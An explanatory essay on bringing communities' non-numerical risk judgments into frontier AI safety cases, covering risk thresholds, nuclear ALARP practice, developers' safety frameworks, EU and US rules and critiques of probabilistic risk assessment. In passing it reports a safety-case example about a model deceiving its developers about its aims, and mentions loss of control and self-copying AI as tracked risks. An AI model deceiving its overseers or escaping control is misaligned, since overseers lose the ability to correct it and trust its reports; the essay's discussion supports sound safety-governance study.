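# Integrating non-quantitative community risk judgments into frontier AI safety cases

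## Safety cases, risk thresholds and judgments that carry no number

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil and gas, where companies prepare them before major decisions and a regulator or another reviewer looks for weaknesses. In recent years, researchers, governments and some developers have adopted the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety cases for these models rest mostly on tests of what a model can do and on experts' estimates. Communities that live with a technology often judge it in other terms. They may describe how it affects relations between old and young, declare a loss unacceptable, or refuse consent. These judgments don't include a probability, and whether a safety case can include them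 depends on how it is structured.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance traditionally meant following design rules for a product. After several accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Under the newer approach, reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe enough. The developer must explain why the tests passed and good practices followed are sufficient, not just list them.

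Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. A very small case for an invented Model M, loosely based on their sketch, could look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next year, offering Model M online to anyone with a free account does not create an unacceptable risk of a biological attack. |
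| Sub-claim 1 | A model below a certain level of skill in laboratory planning gives an attacker no meaningful help. |
| Sub-claim 2 | Model M is below that level, even allowing for a year of improvements in the tools around it. |
| Argument | An attacker who gets no meaningful help from Model M is about as likely to succeed without it, so releasing it adds little risk. |
| Evidence | For sub-claim 1, the record of a consultation in which named experts chose the level. For sub-claim 2, test results, the test scripts and a report by outside testers. |

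In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe enough because it could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it do so. The argument can fail either because experts set the threshold for dangerous capability too high or because testers missed abilities that a determined user would find.

The fuller sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a numerical objective, which treats risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer also allows a margin for a year of expected improvements and some further training, and the safety case expires and must be rewritten once the system has used up that margin. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. They acknowledge critics who think safety cases give false assurance because good ones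 are very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Risk as a sum over scenarios

The numerical objective in that sketch assumes a definition of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two definitions used in international standards. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it more narrowly as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and this is the definition that matters for a safety case.

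Where analysts can measure severity, they commonly combine the two by multiplying them, and then add up the results for all the scenarios they have identified:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario in a given period and s is the severity of the harm if it happens. Suppose a plant could kill people in two ways. A small fire has a probability of 1 in 100 a year and would kill one person, while a large release has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year and would kill 1,000. Each contributes 0.01 expected deaths a year, so the total risk is 0.02. Giving the two accidents equal weight in this sum is a choice, since many people would regard the large release as far worse.

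The formula requires a probability for every scenario, and critics doubt that anyone can supply one for technology as new as frontier AI. It also requires all severities to be in the same unit. Analysts can count deaths and put a price on property damage, but they have no agreed unit for a break between grandparents and grandchildren. Leaving such a harm out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a severity of zero.

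Analysts often use words instead of numbers, rating likelihood as "likely" or "unlikely" and harm as "minor" or "severe", but the same difficulty remains. Somebody still has to judge both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and a community that tells a developer "this knowledge is not yours to give away" has made neither judgment.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A developer with an estimate of risk still needs a rule for deciding whether that risk is too high. Such a rule is called a risk acceptance criterion, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several types. A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm, e.g. that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Other criteria depend on whether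 a company has used the best available technology, or on whether the people affected have consented, so consent is already a recognised basis for accepting a risk.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must have stated safeguards in place. It is used instead of a direct measure of risk because testing whether a model can plan a laboratory procedure is much easier than estimating how many people would die as a result. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, the companies that had set limits for frontier models used capability thresholds.

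A capability threshold does not, by itself, show how much risk remains below it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first set a risk threshold by deciding how much risk would be too much. Companies should then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the ability at which risk would exceed that threshold. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and release decisions rely primarily on it. Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform these decisions but not settle them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and a strict limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. Even so, setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to justify whatever level of risk it happens to face.

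In the case for Model M, most of this judgment is in sub-claim 1. Somebody has decided how much help to an attacker counts as "meaningful", and that decision depends on a view of how much added risk other people should bear. Buhl and colleagues would require the developer to justify the choice of threshold within the safety case. Koessler and colleagues add that every type of acceptance criterion reflects an ethical position, which organisations rarely make explicit. Risk thresholds tend to favour utility, because they capture effects on general welfare more readily than effects on individual liberties. Their designers can partly correct for this. US oil and gas facilities, for instance, have to meet stricter limits where the risk falls on schools, hospitals and prisons.

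### The limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries such as aviation already use risk thresholds. In the US, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, a figure that Koessler and colleagues take from the Federal Aviation Administration. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have one such failure per century on average.

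The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) classes an individual's risk of death from accidents at a site as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues give the same two numbers per plant-year, but ONR's table applies them to an individual's annual risk from the whole site. On a site with two reactors, a limit for each plant would allow twice the total risk. ONR also sets upper and lower figures for accidents that kill 100 people or more, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, so that an average does not hide rare disasters.

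Most nuclear activities fall between the upper and lower limits, in the zone that ONR calls tolerable. Here the regulator concentrates on whether the operator has reduced the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 English court case about a coal mine operator's duties. Whether or not it can afford to, an operator must take a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

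No fixed ratio defines gross disproportion. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* records a suggestion made at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station that the factor should be about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. With a factor of ten, an operator would have to install a filter that prevents £1 million of expected harm unless the filter cost more than £10 million. Such arithmetic can support an ALARP argument, but ONR does not accept it as the whole argument. ONR describes the judgment as primarily qualitative, and its inspectors mainly want to know what more the operator could do and why the operator should not do it.

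The ALARP duty applies at every level of risk, although readers of the three-zone diagrams can think it applies only in the middle zone. The regulator uses the zones to direct its attention. A risk can be broadly acceptable before the operator has met the duty. It can also remain unacceptable after the operator has done everything practicable, as may happen at an old storage site that nobody can simply shut down.

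ONR also distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. A risk is tolerable when society as a whole is willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits and is confident that someone is controlling it properly. A village at the site fence may well see things differently, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 would not reflect that. ONR does not use the numerical framework for security, because an intelligent adversary plans and adapts, which makes numerical estimates unsuitable. Instead, it assesses threats, targets and consequences qualitatively. Deliberate misuse of an AI model involves the same kind of adversary.

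The British framework is under revision. In July, ONR (2026) proposed renaming its numerical targets "risk indicators" and its lower limits "Regulatory Focus Levels", with publication planned by the end of the year. The values it listed as changed concern radiation doses, not the risk of death. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* that the government also intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

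### Four things a community may say

A non-quantitative judgment is a judgment about harm, or about whether harm is acceptable, that comes with no probability or measured magnitude. A community judgment is one that a group reaches through its own procedure, such as an assembly or a council of elders, and holds as a group. It may differ from the average of the members' answers to a questionnaire.

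These names refer to several different things. For example, a developer might plan to release a voice assistant that answers questions about medicinal plants in the language of a small community, where young people have so far learned about plants from their elders. The community might respond in any of these ways.

| Kind of judgment | Example | Can it be true or false? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual report about how harm happens or what the baseline is | "Two of these plants look the same in a photograph, and we tell the poisonous one by its smell." | Yes |
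| Description of relational harm | "Young people who ask the machine stop visiting the elders, and the elders lose their place as teachers." | Yes, but part of it depends on what the relationship means to the community |
| Value judgment about what is acceptable | "No convenience is worth losing that tie." | Not in the way a factual report can |
| Decision to consent or refuse | "We do not agree to the release." | No |

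The factual report contains no number, but it could change the developer's risk estimate. If the developer had not considered a user identifying a plant from a photograph, the estimate's sum over scenarios was missing a term. A botanist can check the report, which may be wrong.

Relational harm is damage to a relationship, such as that between generations, between people and land, or between a people and its knowledge. A description of such harm usually includes something observable. For example, an outsider could count young people's visits to elders before and after a model's release. Whether fewer visits amount to damage depends on what the visits are for, which the community knows better than an outsider. The community could still be mistaken about the cause, e.g. if the young people had left to find work.

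A safety case does not need to resolve whether value judgments can be true or false, which philosophers dispute. A reviewer can establish that the community holds the judgment and how members reached it, but no test of the voice assistant would confirm or refute the judgment itself. Likewise, no experiment could show that 1 in 10,000 is the right risk threshold.

A refusal is an act whose validity depends partly on whether the people who refused had the authority to do so and knew what the developer was proposing. Its effect depends on their standing, i.e. a recognised right to have their judgment count in the decision.

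Speakers rarely keep these kinds apart. "This will break up our families and we won't have it" is at once a prediction, a description of relational harm and a refusal. A developer who records the sentence as "concerns: high" leaves out the refusal. A developer can just as easily mistake a factual report for a mere expression of feeling and never check it, which is arguably more dangerous in the case of the poisonous plant.

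### What an outsider must be able to check

A safety case exists so that someone other than its writer can examine it. In its consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), the regulator expects a trail from claims through arguments to evidence, with evidence that a reader can verify and a text that allows for independent review. Auditability, the property at stake, comes down to three tests:

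1. An outsider can trace the conclusion to its sources.
2. An outsider can check that the people who reached the conclusion followed the procedure they stated.
3. An outsider can see what would change the conclusion.

The case for Model M could pass all three. The experts' names and the test results provide the sources, the consultation record and test scripts make the procedure checkable, and a margin for improvement like the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows when the conclusion lapses. A pass would not prove the conclusion correct, because the experts might have followed their procedure faithfully and still chosen the wrong level.

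An expert's estimate of "one in ten million" fails every one of these tests if there is no record of how the expert reached it. A well-documented ALARP argument can pass them with very few figures, since ONR expects operators to record the options they considered, their criteria and their reasons, and to revisit the assessment when circumstances change. The lack of a number is therefore not a sufficient reason to exclude a community's judgment from a safety case.

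A specialist may be able to follow such a trail while the people at risk cannot. Offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. A community whose words enter a developer's safety case would be in the same position as those workers unless it had a practical way to find its own statement and see what the developer had done with it.

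Community judgments also raise difficulties that test results mostly do not. The source may be knowledge that its holders are not free to publish. The procedure may be oral, and only members may know how to judge it. A refusal may come with no conditions under which it would be withdrawn. The central question is which of the four kinds can still pass the three tests, and where each belongs in a safety case. The report about the poisonous plant looks like evidence, and the loss of the elders' place as teachers could be a harm the objectives have to cover. A value judgment might help to set the threshold. The refusal is the hardest to place. If the developer treats it as evidence, other evidence can outweigh it, but if it is a condition of release, it can stop a model that meets every other requirement.

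## What frontier developers' documents and the rules on them say about community judgment

Frontier developers set out their rules for accepting risk in safety frameworks. These published policies describe which dangerous capabilities a company looks for, what safeguards it will apply if it finds them, and who makes the decisions. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve did. A community's judgment could matter when a company chooses which harms to track, sets the limit on acceptable risk, or decides whether to release a model. The twelve frameworks contain almost no commitment to ask anyone outside the field where the limit on risk should be.

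### Twelve frameworks and one criterion

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the twelve documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four groups of equal weight: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each framework received one of seven scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means that the developer does not mention the matter, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps. A statement that a company "may consider" doing something scores lower than a promise to do it. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it. The overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

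One criterion is whether a developer consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when it sets its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A high score requires a structured process for public input and stated conditions under which regulators must be involved. The table shows this score next to two others that describe the form of the tolerance.

| Developer | Overall score | Tolerance described at least in words | Tolerance includes a probability | Public or regulators consulted on tolerance |
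|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

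Google DeepMind received its 10% score for drawing on research and on information shared through industry forums. This is consultation within the field, so none of the twelve developers had committed to consulting the public.

The criterion has very little weight in the total. Risk analysis and evaluation counts for 25% of the overall score, setting a risk tolerance for 35% of that, the process for setting it for 20% of that, and consultation for half of the process:

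0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.00875

A perfect consultation process would add less than one percentage point to a developer's overall score, so readers cannot judge a developer's consultation from that score. Developers also could not improve much on consultation by copying one another, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 10% on consultation.

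Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, and took them at face value. They would give a zero to a developer that interviews communities but does not mention it in its framework, and a high score to one that promises consultation but never carries it out. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's scores in the table are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and do not reflect version 3, released in February 2026, which moved away from the commitment to pause unilaterally. The revision also shows that outsiders may have little reason to rely on a voluntary promise, since a developer could add a duty to consult in one version and delete it in the next.

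The two middle columns show that developers' own limits are mostly qualitative, so developers can't cite numerical limits as a reason to exclude a community's judgment. No developer states its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Meta scored highest for describing, in words, the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight of the twelve score 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds, and many rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Companies make these judgments internally, and no framework documents how, so outsiders have no stated procedure to check.

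In the versions of their documents that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them judge their safeguards by comparison with those of competitors. Either developer could therefore loosen a limit because a competitor was careless, but the documents did not say that objections from the people exposed to the risk would affect it.

### Which harms developers look for

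Most developers track two to four kinds of risk, chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for adding others. As Stelling and colleagues summarise them, a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

Such a filter would exclude the elders' loss of their role as teachers in the example of the voice assistant for medicinal plants. That loss is plausible and partly measurable, and it may be irremediable if the last elders die before anyone has learned from them. But it would never meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because the whole community might have fewer members than the number of deaths in that definition. Cohere uses a different filter, leaving out some risks, including AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because studies of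 them lack methodological maturity. Oral testimony about a harm that nobody has studied would be unlikely to meet the same standard.

All twelve developers score between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks before release. Nine score 10% or less on monitoring for new risks after release, although Meta scores 63%. At most of these companies, it isn't obvious who would receive a warning that two plants look the same in a photograph.

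Even a developer that had heard the warning might not detect the harm with its usual tests. Ziosi and colleagues, in their April 2026 review of open problems in risk management, consider capability-based criteria poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. Better performance could even accompany greater harm, because a voice assistant that identifies plants more accurately will cause fewer poisonings but also give young people less reason to visit an elder. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, but others doubt that developers can translate such harms into the terms of risk management. Cost-benefit analysis, which a few developers mention as a way of deciding on release, also works badly for harms that nobody can quantify.

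ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for managing AI risk, already lists affected communities among the groups organisations should consider, along with customers, suppliers and regulators. In their review, Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for involving these groups systematically are limited or little used. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, by which they mean that there is broad agreement on what to do but organisations aren't doing it. That seems too optimistic for the cases that matter most. People may agree that a developer should listen to a community without agreeing on what it must do if the community refuses. The review doesn't pursue this, partly because it leaves out communication and consultation to keep its scope manageable, although risk management standards treat them as part of every stage.

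Independent assessors could supply what developers leave out, but a developer often chooses and pays the assessor and defines the scope of the work. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that these conditions favour fast, scalable, quantitative techniques over slower social investigation. Community meetings that take months are much harder to fit into a release schedule than a week of automated tests.

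### Who decides what counts as a hazard

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique from safety engineering, argues that AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power without most of the method. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is decommissioned. Frontier AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to deploy, and they argue that a finished model is safe because testers have not found it doing dangerous things. That argument would not be enough for an aircraft, whose safety depends on design decisions made years before the first test flight.

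The timing matters to communities. If elders object that knowledge about plants was never theirs to give to a company, they are objecting to the training data. With a safety case that covers only deployment, the developer would hear this objection after training the model, when it can restrict the model's answers but can't easily remove what the model has learned. A through-life safety case could record the objection while the developer is still choosing its data.

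Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards belong in a safety case. That decision determines which harms a reviewer sees. Safety engineers usually consider physical and environmental harm, and increasingly some psychological harm. One influential approach to frontier AI safety cases, by Clymer and colleagues, covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues apply this definition to goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards a goal that differs from what they meant. They ask whether the fault becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only when someone can foresee a certain number of deaths.

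Feakins and colleagues don't settle who should decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. In one passage, they write that the relevant and affected stakeholders, such as regulators, users and developers, need to decide. Later they describe the ordinary practice in safety engineering, where a "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under that arrangement, the affected people may influence the decision, but the company makes it. Their worked example is also narrow. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that deceives its developers about its aims.

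They are clearer on the form of the argument. Qualitative reasoning is an accepted method in safety engineering, and the great majority of existing safety analyses for frontier AI are qualitative. The critics still want developers to assess risk systematically and keep a log of hazards. A developer could enter the look-alike plants in such a log today and record what it did about them, without assigning a probability.

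Serious arguments support limiting frontier safety cases to catastrophic harm. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries learned safety gradually from accidents, and that a global or irreversible disaster would leave no chance to do so. Developers have to plan for such events before any have occurred, which takes scarce expertise. A narrow claim is also easier to review, and adding more hazards could mean a less thorough argument about each one. Stopping a model's release deprives everyone who would have benefited from it, which is easier to justify when thousands of lives are at stake. Other laws, such as privacy and consumer protection laws, deal with many of the smaller harms.

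These are good reasons to put the largest harms first, but weaker reasons to leave out small groups, because a harm can be irreversible however few people it affects. A people that loses its last teachers cannot use the experience to do better next time. If a developer considers only catastrophes, its top claim should be equally narrow. A safety case that examines only weapons and deception supports the claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by those routes, but not the claim that it is safe for its users.

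### What European and American rules require

Regulators increasingly rely on the developers' own frameworks. The EU's AI Act places additional legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. These companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter contains the most detailed rules on accepting risk.

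For weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, signatories to the Code must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. A tier does not have to be a number, but a community's refusal could not serve as a tier because it is not a level of capability. For other systemic risks, signatories may use a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable, and a qualitative one could satisfy the Code. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, but the effects must be able to spread at scale. Harm to one small language community would therefore probably fall outside the definition, though harm from an assistant released in three hundred small languages might be covered.

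The Code requires signatories to gather information about each risk beyond their tests of the model. Its suggested methods include community consultations, surveys and other participatory research, e.g. on the effects on vulnerable groups, so factual reports and descriptions of relational harm have a recognised way into the analysis. But a signatory can choose other methods, and no community has a right to set a tier or block a release. Signatories must state whether input from outside actors influences the decision to proceed and, if so, by what process, but they can comply by stating that it does not. As Ziosi and colleagues note, the Code also requires independent external assessors under specified conditions, though their role is to evaluate the model. Signatories send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

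California's SB 53 gives developers more discretion. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their use of third parties to assess it. The statute covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not require numerical thresholds, so a qualitative criterion would satisfy it. It gives the public no part in setting the thresholds.

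SB 53 could make community judgment binding, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution, however, that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a company's framework said it would not release a language model for a community without that community's agreement, the state might be able to enforce that promise, at least where it concerned catastrophic risk. The risk of a fine also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to leave such a promise out of the framework.

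New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 subject to amendments, closely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. They can describe their thresholds in words, and they have no duty to consult the people exposed to the risk. The law in all three jurisdictions allows qualitative criteria but does not require developers to obtain them from a community.

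### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a much more numerical approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's case for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the fragment of text that actually comes next, its loss over N fragments is

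L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. Lower values mean better prediction.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and that the models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Under the chief scientist's proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross the first one until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the limits as based on loss "and other measurements".

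Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to collaborate. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. According to Kaplan's figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. If developers agreed to cap only loss, they could shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

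Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some independent evidence on how much a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, a perplexity cap would slow progress considerably without stopping it, so relying on it as the only limit would be misleading, though it would be useful alongside others.

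A more basic limitation of perplexity for a safety case about people is that it depends only on the model and the test text. It stays the same whether the developer releases the model to ten chemists or to every school in a country, and no change in the relationship between elders and young people could affect it.

Outsiders also cannot reproduce the loss figure or compare it with another company's, because each company measures loss on its own private code. The Rupture Brief found no provision for outside verification in OpenAI's essays, whereas Kaplan raised the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies. Without such access, a loss of 0.76 would be harder to audit than village assembly minutes that recorded who attended, what the developer had told them and how they reached their decision.

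OpenAI also does not derive its reason for having limits from perplexity. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that society must preserve individual agency, freedom and human control. These are value judgments, stated without a probability or a magnitude. Perplexity could help a company notice that it was approaching a limit chosen for such reasons, but could not help it choose the limit.

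## Critiques of probabilistic risk assessment and the replies

Probabilistic risk assessment is the standard method for quantifying the risk of rare accidents. Analysts list the accident scenarios they can foresee, estimate the probability and consequence of each, and combine the results. Aerospace engineers made the method prominent during the Apollo programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries use it too. Critics have long argued that it leaves out scenarios, hides value choices, ignores local knowledge and produces probabilities that nobody can justify. A community could make the same complaints about a developer's safety case. But each complaint has a serious reply, and a flaw in numerical methods is not by itself a reason to trust a community's judgment instead.

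### Three questions and a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. An analyst answers them by listing scenarios, each with its probability and damage. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the completed list.

Take the voice assistant for medicinal plants again, and suppose that its developer foresees three accidents. The figures are invented.

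| Scenario | Probability in a year | People poisoned | Probability × people | Probability of at least this many poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant mishears the name of a plant | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.245 |
| It gives the wrong dose of a common remedy | 0.04 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.045 |
| A faulty update mixes up its plant records | 0.005 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.6 expected poisonings a year, and each scenario contributes the same amount. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. They would keep the last column, which the analyst gets by adding the probabilities from the bottom up, assuming that no two of the accidents happen in the same year. Plotting that column against the number of people poisoned gives a risk curve.

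The curve is itself uncertain. The best-known risk curves for US nuclear plants appeared in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, and a review committee's main criticism was how uncertain they were. Kaplan and Garrick therefore separate frequency, how often something would happen over many trials, from probability, a degree of belief. The developer might be 90% confident that mishearing would poison someone in no more than four years out of ten. Kaplan and Garrick draw a curve for each level of confidence, and regard anything less than this family of curves as an incomplete picture of the risk.

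### Scenarios that nobody listed

Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* objected that the number of possible scenarios is infinite, while any analysis is finite. A scenario left out of the analysis adds nothing to the total risk. Suppose an elder warns the developer about the two look-alike plants, and an analyst puts the probability of a mix-up that poisons eight people at 0.1 a year. Including this scenario adds 0.8 expected poisonings a year, which raises the total from 0.6 to 1.4. Checking the arithmetic behind the earlier figure could not have revealed the omission.

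Kaplan and Garrick accept that incompleteness is a real weakness of risk analysis, but they deny that it is a reason not to build reactors, because whatever people do instead also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too. They are right, but some analyses are more incomplete than others. A community that has learned about plants from its elders for generations has had a long time to find out how that can go wrong, and nobody has comparable experience with the assistant.

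They also propose adding a line for "other" scenarios and estimating their frequency from the fact that none has happened yet. For example, an analyst might start by considering it equally likely that unlisted accidents happen once in 10, 100 or 1,000 years of operation, then use Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities based on the number of years without one.

| True frequency of unlisted accidents | Belief at the start | After 1 clean year | After 100 clean years |
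|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 33% | 31% | under 0.01% |
| Once in 100 years | 33% | 34% | 29% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 33% | 35% | 71% |

An analyst can all but rule out frequent unforeseen accidents after a century of accident-free operation across an industry, but can infer almost nothing from a single year. A developer may replace an AI model before it has been in use much longer than that. The calculation also gives only the frequency for the "other" line, so the analyst still has to guess how much damage an unforeseen accident would do.

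### Value choices in what analysts count

In the US between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in coal mining fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, uses this example in *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (1999). Both figures were correct, so someone responsible for the country's coal supply could say that mining had become safer, while a miners' union could say that it had become more dangerous. An analyst could not decide which measure to use by collecting more data.

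Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports how different groups ranked the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the expected number of deaths per year. Lay people gave weight to features that a sum of expected deaths leaves out, such as dread, lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefits.

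The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that value choices also enter the science itself, through how scientists weigh the risk of reporting a harm that does not exist against the risk of missing one that does. Scientists usually guard more carefully against false alarms. A common study design allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size it is meant to detect. That is reasonable when a mistake only wastes a colleague's time, but if a study misses the harm from a water pollutant, the people who drink the water suffer it. Shrader-Frechette argues that, under uncertainty, protecting the public should take priority over protecting producers from false alarms.

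Agencies had tended to finish their risk analysis and then explain it to the public. *Understanding Risk* (US National Research Council, 1996) recommended that interested and affected people help define the problem at the start, including which harms analysts should study. It also recommended that analysis and deliberation inform each other throughout, but did not propose replacing analysis with deliberation.

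Defenders of the method can accept most of this. Kaplan and Garrick allow damage to have several dimensions, so an analyst can report deaths and property losses separately and leave the weighting to others. They also argue that people never accept a risk in isolation, only as part of an option with its costs and benefits, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if people could get the same benefit more safely. On this view, the analyst informs a decision that depends on values but does not make it. Stating the weights explicitly also makes them easier to dispute than they would be in prose.

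Somebody still has to choose the dimensions. An analyst would think of counting young people's visits to elders only after learning from the community that these visits matter.

### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

In early May 1986, heavy rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the British uplands. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that on 13 May, officials found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of radiocaesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June, the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks.

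Three weeks seemed long enough because a lamb loses about half its caesium every 12 days. On clean grass, a lamb at 1,500 becquerels would drop to about 450 in that time. But scientists also assumed, based on research on lowland clay soils, that the soil would bind the caesium and keep it out of new grass. Upland soils are mostly acidic and rich in organic matter, so the caesium stayed mobile and sheep kept eating it. The Macaulay Institute's *Radiocaesium* gives the same explanation for the failed prediction.

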